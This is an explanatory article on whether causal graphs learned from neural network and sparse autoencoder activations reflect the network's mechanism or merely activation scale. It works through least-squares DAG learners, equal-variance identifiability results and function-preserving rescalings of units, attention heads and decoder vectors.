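# Do causal graphs learned from neural network activations show mechanism or activation scale?

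## Causal graphs, structure learning and network activations

In a causal graph, each node stands for a variable, and an arrow from A to B means that A is a direct cause of B. Most methods for learning these graphs from data look for a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which the arrows never form a loop. Biologists and medical researchers use these methods when experiments are too expensive or impossible. More recently, some researchers have applied them to neural networks. They record the values that a network's internal units produce on many inputs (the units' activations), run a structure-learning algorithm on them, and read the resulting graph as a map of the network's computation.

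In a causal graph, the arrow X → Y means that if an experimenter holds every other variable in the graph fixed, forcing X to vary will make Y vary, but forcing Y to vary will not change X (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019, *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*). Forcing a variable to take a chosen value is called an intervention. An arrow describes a direct effect only relative to the variables in the graph. If A affects B only through C, then A → B belongs in a graph that omits C but not in one that includes it.

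### Two models, one dataset

The simplest way to attach numbers to a DAG is a linear structural equation model, or linear SEM. Each variable equals a weighted sum of its parents (the variables with arrows into it) plus a noise term of its own, and the noise terms are independent of one another. For the graph A → B the equations are

A = N_A
B = wA + N_B

If w is 2 and both noise terms are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, then A has variance 1, B has variance 2² × 1 + 1 = 5, and their covariance is 2. A model with the arrow reversed can produce the same variances and covariance.

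| | A → B | B → A |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | A = N_A; B = 2A + N_B | B = N_B; A = 0.4B + N_A |
| Noise variance of A and of B | 1 and 1 | 0.2 and 5 |
| Variance of A, variance of B, covariance | 1, 5, 2 | 1, 5, 2 |
| Average of B after someone sets A to 3 | 6 | 0 |

Those variances and the covariance fully describe a zero-mean Gaussian pair, so no amount of passive observation can distinguish the two models, but a single experiment can.

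Data on three variables provide a little more information about the causal graph. Squires and Uhler (2022), in *Causal Structure Learning*, compare four small graphs. In the chain X → Y → Z, the reversed chain X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z, X and Z are dependent but become independent once Y is known. In the collider X → Y ← Z, X and Z are independent but become dependent once Y is known. For Gaussian data, the correlation of X with Z in the chains and the fork equals the correlation of X with Y times that of Y with Z. In the collider, it is zero. The collider can therefore be identified from data, but the other three graphs cannot be distinguished from one another. They form a Markov equivalence class, which is a set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. Multiplying a variable by a positive constant does not change its correlations, so none of this information is lost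 when the units change.

Learning even the equivalence class requires assuming faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the graph implies it, never because two effects cancel. Peters and Bühlmann (2012), in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances*, simulated a violation in which X₁ raised X₃ directly and lowered it by the same amount through X₂. Two standard algorithms returned the collider X₁ → X₂ ← X₃ in all 100 runs, omitting the edge from X₁ to X₃ and reversing the edge from X₂ to X₃.

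### Three families of algorithm

One family of structure learning methods relies on independence tests. The PC algorithm, an early and still common example, starts by joining every pair of variables. It deletes an edge if the pair is independent given some set of neighbours, then orients the colliders it can identify and any other edges whose direction follows from them. The remaining edges stay undirected.

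Score-based methods score candidate graphs, usually by measuring fit with a penalty for extra edges, and search for the graph with the best score. The search cannot be exhaustive, since 20 variables already allow 2.3 × 10⁷² DAGs. Some algorithms change one edge at a time, while others, such as NOTEARS (2018), minimise a least-squares score by continuous optimisation.

Methods in the third family obtain a single DAG by making assumptions about the noise or the form of the equations. For instance, if effects are linear and the noise is not Gaussian, the noise is independent of the supposed cause only when the arrow points in the correct direction.

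Peters and Bühlmann added another assumption of this sort, that all noise terms have the same variance. They proved that this makes the DAG identifiable even in a linear Gaussian model. In the example above, an analyst who trusted the assumption would accept A → B, with noise variances 1 and 1, and reject the reversal, with 0.2 and 5. But whether the assumption holds depends on the units. If every recorded value of A is multiplied by 5, the model A → B has noise variances 25 and 1, the model B → A has 5 and 5, and the same analyst would accept B → A. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, raise this objection to every method that uses the scale of the data. They argue that the choice between metres and yards is arbitrary, and that an unknown rescaling can break a condition that held before.

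### Measuring the error in a graph

When the true graph is known, the usual measure of error is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of edges to add, delete or reverse to turn the estimated graph into the true one. A reversed edge counts as two errors in the 2012 simulations, but as one in many other studies.

SHD penalizes an extra edge and a reversed edge roughly equally, though they can differ greatly in how much they affect predictions about experiments. *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2013) proposes counting the ordered pairs of variables for which the estimated graph wrongly predicts how the second variable responds to an intervention on the first. The prediction adjusts for the first variable's parents in the estimated graph. In the paper's example, X₁ causes X₂, and both cause three other variables. Adding an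 edge between two of those three gives an SHD of 1 and an SID of 0. Reversing the edge between X₁ and X₂ instead also gives an SHD of 1, but the SID is 8, because the graph wrongly predicts the effects of X₁ and X₂ on each other and on the other three variables.

A graph that contains every edge the correct ordering allows has an SID of zero, however many of those edges are false. *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) also notes that SID is not a metric, since swapping the two graphs can change the count. SID penalizes wrong directions heavily and surplus edges lightly, while SHD counts both kinds of error in a single total.

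### From a running network to a table of numbers

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard architecture, each layer has an attention block and a feedforward block, or MLP. The attention block has several attention heads that move information between token positions. Both blocks add their output to each token's vector, which is known as the residual stream.

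Researchers can record any of these quantities. A neuron is one coordinate of such a vector, and its activation is a single number. An attention head outputs a whole vector, which researchers must summarise or split into coordinates before using it as a variable. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the units that interpretability studies use, explains that neurons and heads are native parts of the model and easy to list, but that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

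Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a popular answer to that problem. An SAE is a small auxiliary network that rebuilds an activation vector h from a much longer list of features z, few of which are active on any one input:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here σ is a nonlinear function and ĥ is the reconstructed vector. Training penalises reconstruction error and a lack of sparsity in z. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and many features match a recognisable concept, such as words ending in "-self". The reconstruction is imperfect, and the features come from a separate module, so they may not be faithful to the original model. To keep the reconstruction error from disturbing the network, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) splices the SAE into the model's computation and adds back the part of the vector that the SAE missed. The spliced model then gives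 the same outputs as the original until someone changes a feature.

SAE feature activations need little more than averaging before a structure-learning algorithm can use them. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, ran 8,551 sentences through GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model, and computed 32,768 SAE features at each layer. They averaged each feature over the tokens of a sentence, which discards word order and gives one number per feature per sentence. The result is a table with features as variables and sentences as observations, much like a biological table of genes and cells. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, built a smaller table of the same kind and gave it to a least-squares DAG learner.

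The analogy with biology fails for the noise term. Running the same prompt twice gives identical activations, so a network has none of the independent random disturbances that a linear SEM assumes. Yin and colleagues interpret the noise term as linearisation error, the part of a nonlinear computation that a weighted sum does not capture. This error is not guaranteed to be independent of the parents. The residual stream also carries contributions from units outside the table, which can act as hidden common causes. The theorems that guarantee recovery of the true graph assume that neither problem occurs, so Yin and colleagues do not rely on them.

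Researchers are drawn to learning graphs from recorded activations because it takes far fewer runs of the network than intervening on each feature. Unlike a biologist who can only observe, an interpretability researcher can rerun a network with one activation altered and see exactly what changes. But two adjacent layers with 32,768 features each have more than a billion candidate edges between them. Even if each run altered one feature in the earlier layer and measured all its effects in the later one, covering every feature would take 32,768 runs per prompt, while recording the activations takes one run.

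Gradient-based approximations to intervention have already closed much of that gap. On a benchmark of small transformers, Yin and colleagues' sparse regression took 16.3 seconds per case, compared with 49.1 seconds for the strongest approximation they tested. This threefold speedup is useful but much smaller than one would expect from the number of edges alone.

### Mechanism and scale

"Causal graph" has several meanings in language model research. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) distinguish graphs over a model's internal components from graphs of how real-world concepts shape a text and graphs of the concepts a model perceives in a text. Activation graphs are of the internal kind, and they can be judged against an objective standard, the network's own computation. As Mueller and colleagues put it, that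 computation is by definition the full causal graph from input to output. An edge can run only from something computed earlier to something computed later.

Here, "mechanism" refers to which parts of the network's computation depend on which others. A is part of the mechanism for B if changing A inside the running network changes B. To test this, a researcher replaces A's activation with zero, its average, or its value on another prompt, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and compares B before and after. Mueller and colleagues caution that the choice of replacement value affects which components appear important, so the test has to specify that value.

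A learned graph reflects mechanism if its edges predict the results of interventions, and scale if its edges change when someone rescales the units without changing the function the network computes. For example, multiplying one SAE feature's activations by 10 and dividing its decoder weights by 10 leaves the reconstructed vector ĥ unchanged, along with everything the network computes from it. If changing feature A changed feature B before the rescaling, it still does afterward. So if the algorithm reverses its arrow between A and B, at least one of its two answers is wrong, and we can't tell which from the recorded activations alone.

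Rescaling activations can reverse the direction of an edge without removing it, because two units stay correlated whatever their scale. An edge can also be stable but false. Yin and colleagues fixed all directions in advance by layer order, but their graph for GPT-2 small still linked a hunger-and-thirst feature in layer 11 to a "-self" feature in layer 12. They judge the link spurious, probably a result of the two concepts often appearing in the same sentence.

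Activation scale and mechanism can also agree by chance. If variance rises from earlier units to later ones in a network, an algorithm that draws arrows from low-variance units to high-variance ones will recover the order of computation, and interventions will confirm those arrows. The same algorithm would get the arrows wrong in a network where variance falls with depth, or in the first network if its activations were rescaled to reverse the variance order.

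## How a least-squares score chooses the direction of an edge

The simplest account of how least squares orients an edge comes from NOTEARS, the algorithm most continuous DAG learners build on. In *DAGs with NO TEARS*, Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018) represented a graph as a matrix of real numbers, which made continuous optimisation possible.

### The NOTEARS objective

For d variables, the matrix W has d rows and d columns. Its entry w_ij is the weight of variable i in the equation for variable j, and a zero means that no arrow runs from i to j. If X is the data table, with n rows of observations, then XW is the table of predictions. NOTEARS minimises

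F(W) = (1/2n) ‖X − XW‖² + λ‖W‖₁

Here ‖X − XW‖² is the sum of all squared prediction errors, and ‖W‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. For data with mean zero, the first term is half the sum of the residual variances. The prediction for a variable without parents is zero, so the variable contributes its whole variance to that sum. The second term, the L1 penalty, drives small weights to exactly zero.

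Nothing in F(W) rules out loops. If two variables are correlated, each helps to predict the other, so the loss is lowest when arrows run both ways. Zheng and colleagues therefore minimise F(W) subject to h(W) = 0, where

h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d

The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so W∘W contains the squared weights, and positive and negative weights can't cancel. The exponential of a matrix M is the series I + M + M²/2! + M³/3! + …, and the trace (tr) adds up the diagonal entries. The i-th diagonal entry of (W∘W)ᵏ adds up all the routes that leave variable i and return to it in k steps, counting each route as the product of the squared weights along it. The identity matrix I contributes d to the trace, which the formula subtracts. The remaining terms are non-negative, and their sum is zero only if no route returns to its starting point, which means the graph is a DAG. For two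 variables with weights a and b on the two possible arrows, h is 2cosh(ab) − 2, or roughly a²b², which is zero exactly when at least one arrow is missing.

The solver handles the constraint with a standard technique, the augmented Lagrangian. It minimises

F(W) + α h(W) + (κ/2) h(W)²

without any constraint, then increases α by κh(W), raises κ if h is not shrinking fast enough, and repeats. Loops become more and more expensive until h falls below a tolerance such as 10⁻⁸, usually in fewer than ten rounds. A final step deletes every edge whose absolute weight is below a fixed threshold.

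Kaiser and Sipos (2021), in *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*, tracked the edge weights across optimization rounds. Early on, two correlated variables have sizeable weights in both directions. As the penalty on loops grows, one of the two weights goes to zero, and the first round largely determines which one.

NOTEARS can stop at a local minimum of the score. But when Zheng and colleagues compared it with an exact solver on ten-variable graphs, its scores were close to the global minimum (5.02 against 4.97 in one setting with 1,000 samples). The lowest-scoring graph is therefore a reasonable guide to what NOTEARS returns, at least on small problems.

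### GOLEM-EV and DAGMA

Ng, Ghassami and Zhang (2020), in *On the Role of Sparsity and DAG Constraints for Learning Linear DAGs*, replaced the least-squares loss with a Gaussian likelihood. Their GOLEM-EV, where EV stands for equal variances, minimises

(d/2) log ‖X − XW‖² − log|det(I − W)| + λ₁‖W‖₁ + λ₂h(W)

The acyclicity function is now an ordinary penalty with a fixed coefficient, so the solver needs only one unconstrained minimisation. The determinant term helps to discourage loops. It is zero for a DAG because listing the variables in causal order makes I − W triangular with ones on the diagonal, which gives a determinant of 1. The remaining fit term increases with the sum of squared errors so, as Ng and colleagues point out, this likelihood and least squares have the same minimisers among DAGs.

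They also report that GOLEM-EV is robust to "weight scaling", which here means changing the strength of the true effects, not the units of the variables. They multiplied the true edge weights by factors from 0.3 to 1.0 and simulated fresh data with equal noise variances each time, so the equal-variance assumption always held.

Bello, Aragam and Ravikumar (2022), in *DAGMA*, kept the least-squares loss for linear models and changed the acyclicity function to

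−log det(sI − W∘W) + d log s

for a constant s larger than every eigenvalue of W∘W in absolute value. This too is zero only for a DAG. Its advantage lies in long loops. The exponential in NOTEARS divides the contribution of a k-step loop by k!, so a ring of 13 variables with weights of 1 or −1 gives h ≈ 10⁻⁹, which solvers typically treat as zero. The log-determinant does not shrink long loops in this way, and it runs about ten times faster. DAGMA also drops the augmented Lagrangian. It multiplies the score by a factor μ, adds the acyclicity function, and solves the problem again and again as μ falls towards zero.

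None of these changes makes the method less sensitive to units. If an analyst multiplies each variable i by a constant c_i, the weight w_ij must become w_ij c_j/c_i for the model to make the same predictions. These factors cancel around any closed loop, so both acyclicity functions and the determinant in GOLEM-EV keep their values. Units affect the result only through the squared errors, the L1 penalty and the final threshold.

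### The two-variable case

Leave aside the factor of ½ and, for the moment, the L1 penalty. Let X and Y have correlation ρ. In the graph X → Y, X has no parents and contributes Var X. Regressing Y on X removes a share ρ² of the variance of Y and leaves the rest. The same reasoning applies to the reversed graph, so

score(X → Y) = Var X + (1 − ρ²) Var Y
score(Y → X) = Var Y + (1 − ρ²) Var X

and the difference is

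score(X → Y) − score(Y → X) = ρ² (Var X − Var Y)

The method chooses the direction with the lower score, so the arrow always runs from the variable with the smaller variance to the one with the larger variance. The correlation affects how far apart the two scores are, but because ρ² can't be negative, it can't change which score is lower. Reisach and colleagues derive the same rule.

For example, let A have variance 1 and let B = 0.8A + N, where the noise N also has variance 1. Then B has variance 1.64 and ρ² is 0.39.

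| Graph and units | Residual variances of A and B | Sum (the score) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B, original units | 1 and 1 | 2.00 | 1 |
| B → A, original units | 0.61 and 1.64 | 2.25 | 1 |
| A → B, A doubled | 4 and 1 | 5.00 | 4 |
| B → A, A doubled | 2.44 and 1.64 | 4.08 | 4 |

In the original units, the score correctly favours A → B. If the recorded values of A are doubled, it favours B → A, although the correlation is the same. The preferred direction reverses once the variance of A passes 1.64, which requires multiplying A by only about 1.28. The example also shows why least squares needs a strict ban on loops. In the original units, a graph with both arrows would score 0.61 + 1 = 1.61, lower than the score of either DAG.

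The L1 penalty does not change the direction rule. With the factor of ½ restored and the best weight for each graph, the penalised score of X → Y is

½(Var X + Var Y) − (|Cov(X, Y)| − λ)² / (2 Var X)

provided that λ is smaller than the absolute covariance. The score of Y → X is the same except that Var Y replaces Var X in the denominator. The variable with the smaller variance still ends up at the tail of the arrow, whatever the value of λ.

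The penalty affects whether there is an edge at all. Any non-zero correlation produces an edge without the penalty, but with it the edge vanishes once λ reaches |Cov(X, Y)|, which depends on the units of X and Y. In the example the covariance is 0.8, so the edge remains when λ is 0.5. If the analyst halves A, the covariance drops to 0.4 and the same λ deletes the edge. The final threshold has a similar effect, because the weight of X → Y is ρ times the standard deviation of Y divided by that of X. A fixed penalty or threshold therefore makes the existence of an edge depend on scale too. A strong correlation makes rescaling somewhat less likely to delete the edge, but it doesn't stop rescaling from reversing it.

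### More than two variables

Adding parents never increases a variable's residual variance, so some ordering of the d variables always achieves the lowest unpenalised score when each variable has all the earlier ones as parents, possibly with some weights equal to zero.

The residuals from such a sequence of regressions are uncorrelated with one another. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the variables and D is the diagonal matrix of residual variances r₁, …, r_d, then

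(I − W)ᵀ Σ (I − W) = D

Since I − W has determinant 1 for any DAG, taking determinants on both sides gives

r₁ × r₂ × … × r_d = det Σ

The right-hand side is the same for every ordering, so all complete orderings have the same product of residual variances, as the table above shows for two variables. They differ only in the sum. Positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are all equal. Minimising the sum therefore selects the ordering whose residual variances are closest to equal, meaning that their arithmetic mean is closest to their geometric mean.

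A useful consequence concerns two neighbours in an ordering, U and V, that come after a set P of earlier variables. Swapping U and V changes only their own residual variances, so the two-variable formula applies to whatever is left of them after regression on P:

score(U before V) − score(V before U) = ρ²(U, V | P) × [Var(U | P) − Var(V | P)]

Here ρ(U, V | P) is the correlation between what is left of U and what is left of V. With three or more variables, then, the comparison is between remaining variances, which can rank variables differently from their raw variances. A model from Reisach and colleagues illustrates the difference:

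A = N_A
B = A + N_B
C = (A + B)/√2 + N_C

with noise variances of 4, 3 and 1. The variances of A, B and C are 4, 7 and 10.5, so simply sorting by variance gives the true order. Least squares does not. After regression on A, B has a variance of 3 left and C has only 2.5. The true order has residual variances of 4, 3 and 1, which sum to 8. The order A, C, B has 4, 2.5 and 1.2, which sum to 7.7. Both products are 12. The least-squares graph therefore has the arrow between B and C pointing the wrong way.

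The determinant argument also shows that any ordering, even the exact reverse of the true one, is optimal in some set of units, unless some variable is an exact linear function of others. Dividing each variable by the square root of its residual variance under a chosen ordering makes every residual variance in that ordering 1, which gives the lowest possible sum. Kaiser and Sipos reach the same conclusion by increasing the variance of one variable until NOTEARS turns it from a source of arrows into a target. They argue that repeating this for each variable can produce any ordering.

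### When least squares finds the true graph

In the true causal order, the residual variances are the variances of the noise terms. If those are all equal, the true graph reaches the minimum. Peters and Bühlmann prove that no other graph reaches it when the noise is Gaussian. They suppose that two different DAGs, both with equal noise variances, generate the same distribution. They then look for two variables L and Y that share all their other parents in both graphs but have opposite arrows between them. The main step is to apply the two-variable rule to L and Y with the shared parents held fixed. L then varies only through its own noise if the arrow is L → Y, and varies more than that if the arrow is Y → L. L cannot have both variances in one distribution, so the two graphs cannot both generate it.

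The theorem also holds if the noise variances are unequal but their ratios are known in advance, since the analyst can then rescale the variables to make the noise variances equal.

Real noise variances are unlikely to be exactly equal. Peters and Bühlmann simulated ten-variable graphs with noise variances drawn from the range 1 − a to 1 + a. Their greedy search, which assumes equal variances, lost accuracy only gradually as a grew, and even at large a it did no worse than the PC algorithm. Comparing penalised likelihoods can also show that the assumption is false. A model with equal variances always scored better than one with free variances at a = 0, in 36% of runs at a = 0.3, and never from a = 0.7 upward. But a good fit does not show that the arrows are right, since the rescaling described above makes the noise variances equal for any chosen ordering.

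Loh and Bühlmann (2013), in *High-dimensional learning of linear causal networks via inverse covariance estimation*, extended the theorem to non-Gaussian noise and worked out how wrong the assumed variances can be before it fails. Their score divides each variable's residual variance by an assumed noise variance. If the assumed variances are correct up to a common factor, only the true weights minimise the score. If they are exactly correct, the minimum score is d, the number of variables. Ordinary least squares is the special case in which every assumed variance is 1.

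To state the tolerance, let a_max and a_min be the largest and smallest ratios of true to assumed noise variance. Let ξ be the gap between the score of the true graph and that of the best graph that lacks at least one true edge, both computed with the correct noise variances. The true weights minimise the score if

a_max / a_min ≤ 1 + ξ/d

and are the only minimiser if the inequality is strict. The proof is short. Under the assumed variances, the true graph scores at most d × a_max, while any graph that lacks a true edge scores at least (d + ξ) × a_min.

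For A and B in their original units, the gap ξ is 0.25 and the number of variables d is 2, so the condition holds for noise-variance ratios up to 1.125. Doubling A creates a ratio of 4. The arrow doesn't reverse until the ratio reaches 1.64, so the condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. It also doesn't account for which variance is larger. Shrinking A can make the noise variances just as unequal, but it never reverses the arrow. The condition becomes very strict in large graphs. With the same gap and 100 variables, it holds only up to a ratio of 1.0025. Some of this strictness is avoidable because variables with the same parents in both graphs cancel out of the comparison. Loh and Bühlmann also define a gap that counts only the variables whose parents differ.

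The same paper shows that ordinary least squares can favour the wrong direction. In its example, X₂ = −X₁/2 + N₂, with noise variances of 1 for X₁ and ¼ for X₂. The true graph scores 1.25 and the reversed graph scores 1 (lower is better). Five years later, Zheng and colleagues introduced NOTEARS and cited this paper, among others, for the claim that minimising the least-squares loss recovers a true DAG. They left the conditions for this to the cited papers.

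Park and Kim (2019), in *Identifiability of Gaussian Linear Structural Equation Models*, replaced near-equality with an inequality. Number the variables in their true causal order. For each variable j and each of its descendants k, the condition is

σ_j² < σ_k² + E[Var(E(X_k | parents of k) | X₁, …, X_{j−1})]

The left side is the noise variance of j, which is the variance remaining in j once all the earlier variables are known. The right side is the variance remaining in k given those same variables, which comes from k's own noise and from ancestors not yet in the list. If the condition holds throughout, an algorithm can rebuild the causal order by repeatedly choosing the variable with the smallest remaining variance.

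For two variables with X₁ → X₂ and weight β, the condition becomes σ₂²/σ₁² > 1 − β², or equivalently Var X₁ < Var X₂. Noise variances can therefore differ greatly, as long as the later variables have enough variance. A and B satisfy the condition in their original units, where the noise ratio is 1 and 1 − β² is 0.36. They fail it after A is doubled, because the noise ratio drops to 0.25 and the weight to 0.4, which raises 1 − β² to 0.84. The three-variable model with the reversed arrow between B and C also fails, because B's remaining variance of 3 exceeds C's 2.5.

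The swap formula implies that, under Park and Kim's condition, swapping two neighbours in the true order never lowers the least-squares score. Their theorem concerns the step-by-step algorithm and does not establish that the true order has a lower score than every other order.

### Why standardising the data does not help

Rescaling every variable to variance one removes the effect of units, but with two variables it also makes both directions score the same. The difference between their scores, ρ²(Var X − Var Y), is then zero, so any arrow the algorithm returns reflects details of the optimiser or rounding error.

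With three or more variables, the score distinguishes between graphs again, but its preference is poorly justified. After standardisation, each variable's noise variance equals the share of its variance that its parents do not explain. That share is 1 for a variable without parents and less than 1 for a variable with parents. So if the true graph has any edge, the noise variances are unequal after standardisation, even if they were equal in the raw data, and the equal-variance theorem cannot apply.

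This happens in a collider. Let X₁ and X₃ be independent with variance 1, and let X₂ = √2 X₁ + √2 X₃ + N, where N also has variance 1, so all the noise variances are equal. X₂ has variance 5, and its squared correlation with each parent is 0.4.

| Graph | Score in original units | Residual variances of X₁, X₂, X₃ after standardising | Score after standardising | Product after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
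| X₁ → X₂ ← X₃ (true) | 3.00 | 1, 0.20, 1 | 2.20 | 0.20 |
| X₁ → X₂, X₁ → X₃, X₂ → X₃ | 4.33 | 1, 0.60, 0.33 | 1.93 | 0.20 |
| X₁ ← X₂ → X₃ | 6.20 | 0.60, 1, 0.60 | 2.20 | 0.36 |
| X₁ → X₂ → X₃ | 4.60 | 1, 0.60, 0.60 | 2.20 | 0.36 |

In the original units, the true graph clearly scores best. After standardisation, a graph with three edges scores better. It reverses the arrow between X₂ and X₃ and adds one between the independent variables X₁ and X₃. The extra arrow improves the score because X₁ and X₃ become dependent once X₂ is known. Its weight is −0.67, larger in magnitude than the 0.63 on each true edge, so no threshold could remove it and keep the true edges.

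The tie with the fork X₁ ← X₂ → X₃ is a more basic failure, because the fork is not Markov equivalent to the collider. The fork implies a correlation of 0.4 between X₁ and X₃, which are uncorrelated in the data. The sum of residual variances does not reflect this conflict, but their product does. The product is 0.36 for the fork, whereas it equals the determinant, 0.20, for every graph consistent with the data's independences. A Gaussian likelihood that lets the noise variances differ depends on the product instead of the sum.

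The L1 penalty in the NOTEARS objective does not recover the collider either. The wrong three-edge graph still scores best for any λ below about 0.245. Above that value the extra edge disappears, but the collider, the fork and both chains have exactly the same penalised score. At λ = 0.63 all the edges disappear. Zheng and colleagues used λ values of 0 and 0.5 in their comparison with the exact solver. On this standardised collider, 0 would select the three-edge graph and 0.5 would leave the direction of both edges undetermined.

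## What the scale of an activation means in a neural network

The size of an activation depends on the network's weights, and many different sets of weights compute the same function. The variance of a unit's activation therefore depends partly on which of those sets training produced.

### Rescaling a ReLU unit

A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If z is the total and α is any positive number, then

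ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z)

Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by α therefore multiplies its activation by α on every input. Dividing its outgoing weights by α cancels this change for later units, so the network computes the same function, but the unit's variance is α² times as large. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, points out that rescaling each unit separately can put the units in any order of variance, as long as their activations vary.

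Two units in sequence are enough to show what this does to a learned graph:

h₁ = ReLU(10 + u)
h₂ = ReLU(0.8h₁ + v)

Here u and v are independent Gaussian quantities that depend on the input, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The bias of 10 keeps both units positive on almost every input, so they behave linearly and have the same variances as A and B in the earlier two-variable example. We now double h₁'s incoming weight and bias, and halve its outgoing weight.

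| | Original weights | Rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | ReLU(10 + u) | ReLU(20 + 2u) |
| h₂ | ReLU(0.8h₁ + v) | ReLU(0.4h₁ + v) |
| Variances of h₁ and h₂ | 1 and 1.64 | 4 and 1.64 |
| h₂ with h₁ held at its mean | ReLU(8 + v) | ReLU(8 + v) |
| Least-squares score of h₁ → h₂ | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Least-squares score of h₂ → h₁ | 2.25 | 4.08 |

The preferred arrow reverses because the score favours the lower-variance variable as the cause, but the mechanism stays the same. Mean-ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over the dataset, has the same effect in both networks. When u is 1.5, mean-ablating h₁ lowers h₂ by 1.2 with either set of weights. Changing h₂ never affects h₁, because the network computes h₁ first.

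Setting h₁ to zero, or to its value on another input, also has the same effect in both networks, because the replacement value scales with the unit. But adding a fixed amount to h₁ has different effects. Raising h₁ by 1 raises h₂ by 0.8 in the original network and by 0.4 in the rescaled one, so the effect per unit of activation depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, as the variance does.

Asiaee tested how such rescalings affect variance-based pruning, which compresses a network by removing its low-variance units. In a small image classifier with 256 units in its last hidden layer, Asiaee multiplied each of those units' activations by a random factor between 0.01 and 100 and adjusted the outgoing weights to match. This rescaling changed the classifier's outputs by less than 10⁻⁵. But when pruning kept the half of the units with the highest variance, the sets kept before and after rescaling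 had an overlap (shared units divided by all units in either set) of only 0.35, about the same as for two random halves. With factors between 0.1 and 10, the overlap was 0.37. Multiplying each unit's variance by the squared length of its outgoing weight vector cancels the factors, and pruning by this score kept the same units every time.

### Rescaling inside a transformer

Many transformers do not use ReLU. The MLPs in GPT-2 use GELU, a smooth function for which the identity above fails, so no exact rescaling of this kind exists for their neurons. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, lists the pairs of transformer matrices that do allow one. In the gated MLP known as SwiGLU, which Llama-style models use, the output is

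W_down [Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)]

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The branch W_up x enters linearly. Multiplying row j of W_up by c and dividing column j of W_down by c therefore multiplies the activation of neuron j by c and leaves the output unchanged. W_gate has to stay as it is, because Swish is nonlinear.

Attention heads have the same freedom. A head forms a value vector at each token position, takes a weighted average of these vectors, and passes the result through an output matrix into the residual stream. Its contribution is

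P (X W_V + b_V) W_O

where P contains the attention weights. Multiplying W_V and b_V by c and dividing W_O by c changes the scale of the head's internal vector but not its contribution. The query and key matrices, which determine P, can trade scale in the same way. According to Kim, these rescalings remain exact with rotary position embeddings and RMS normalisation, two common features of recent models. Where several heads share keys and values, one factor applies to the whole group.

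Recording a head after W_O therefore measures the size of what the head adds to the residual stream, whereas the scale of the vector before W_O is a convention. The coordinates before W_O are also arbitrary. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, shows that any invertible matrix can be inserted between W_V and W_O, along with its inverse, without changing the head's output. Such a matrix can mix the head's coordinates, which changes their correlations. A graph over these coordinates could then gain, lose or reverse edges even though the head does exactly what it did before.

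Changes that preserve a network's function also happen in ordinary use. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) gives examples from quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Some quantisation methods first equalise the weight ranges of adjacent layers or shift scale from activations into weights. Activations recorded before and after such a step could produce different causal graphs for the same function.

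The same study examined eight public models and found that their paired attention matrices were already close to balanced, or similar in overall size. Balancing them fully required factors between 0.837 and 1.077. Trained models may therefore lack the extreme imbalances of Asiaee's test. But balanced weights do not determine the order of activation variances, and a factor of only about 1.28 reverses the arrow between h₁ and h₂.

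Rescaling can greatly change the results of methods that rank components by scale-dependent quantities. Kim rescaled query and key matrices in a text classifier without changing its predictions, then removed 22 attention heads from both the original and rescaled versions according to the size of their gradients. Afterwards, one version had an accuracy of 50.92% and the other 94.84%, although only four of the 22 removed heads differed. This was the largest gap in 14 such tests.

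Scale does affect further training, but that is a separate matter from which activations currently influence which others. In Kim's training experiments, rescaling a 123.8-million-parameter language model barely changed its loss at first. After further training, though, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.78 higher than that of an unmodified copy. Standard optimisers do not adjust the size of their updates to match the rescaled weights, so the two copies stop computing the same function once training resumes.

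### The length of a decoder vector

The scale of an SAE feature is also a convention, because reconstruction error does not determine it. Multiplying the feature's activation z_i by any positive c and dividing its decoder vector d_i by c leaves the reconstruction unchanged. With a ReLU encoder, multiplying the feature's encoder weights and bias by c produces the rescaled activation exactly.

Many SAEs have an L1 penalty on their activations to encourage sparsity. Training could reduce this penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to match. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) prevents this in the usual way, by fixing every decoder vector at length 1. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026), the optimiser enforces this constraint by removing the part of each gradient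 that points along the decoder vector, taking a step, and then rescaling the vector to length 1 to correct any remaining drift.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe an alternative to fixing the decoder vectors at unit length. It leaves their lengths free and penalises z_i‖d_i‖, which doesn't change when z_i is multiplied by a positive constant c and d_i is divided by c. For example, a feature with activation 3 and a decoder vector of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 1.5. The researchers convert the trained SAE to unit-norm form by multiplying each feature's encoder weights and bias by ‖d_i‖ and dividing d_i by the same number, which leaves the predictions unchanged. An analyst who skipped this step would give a structure-learning algorithm variances that depend on the decoder lengths. These lengths are initialised between 0.05 and 1, a choice the researchers call unprincipled.

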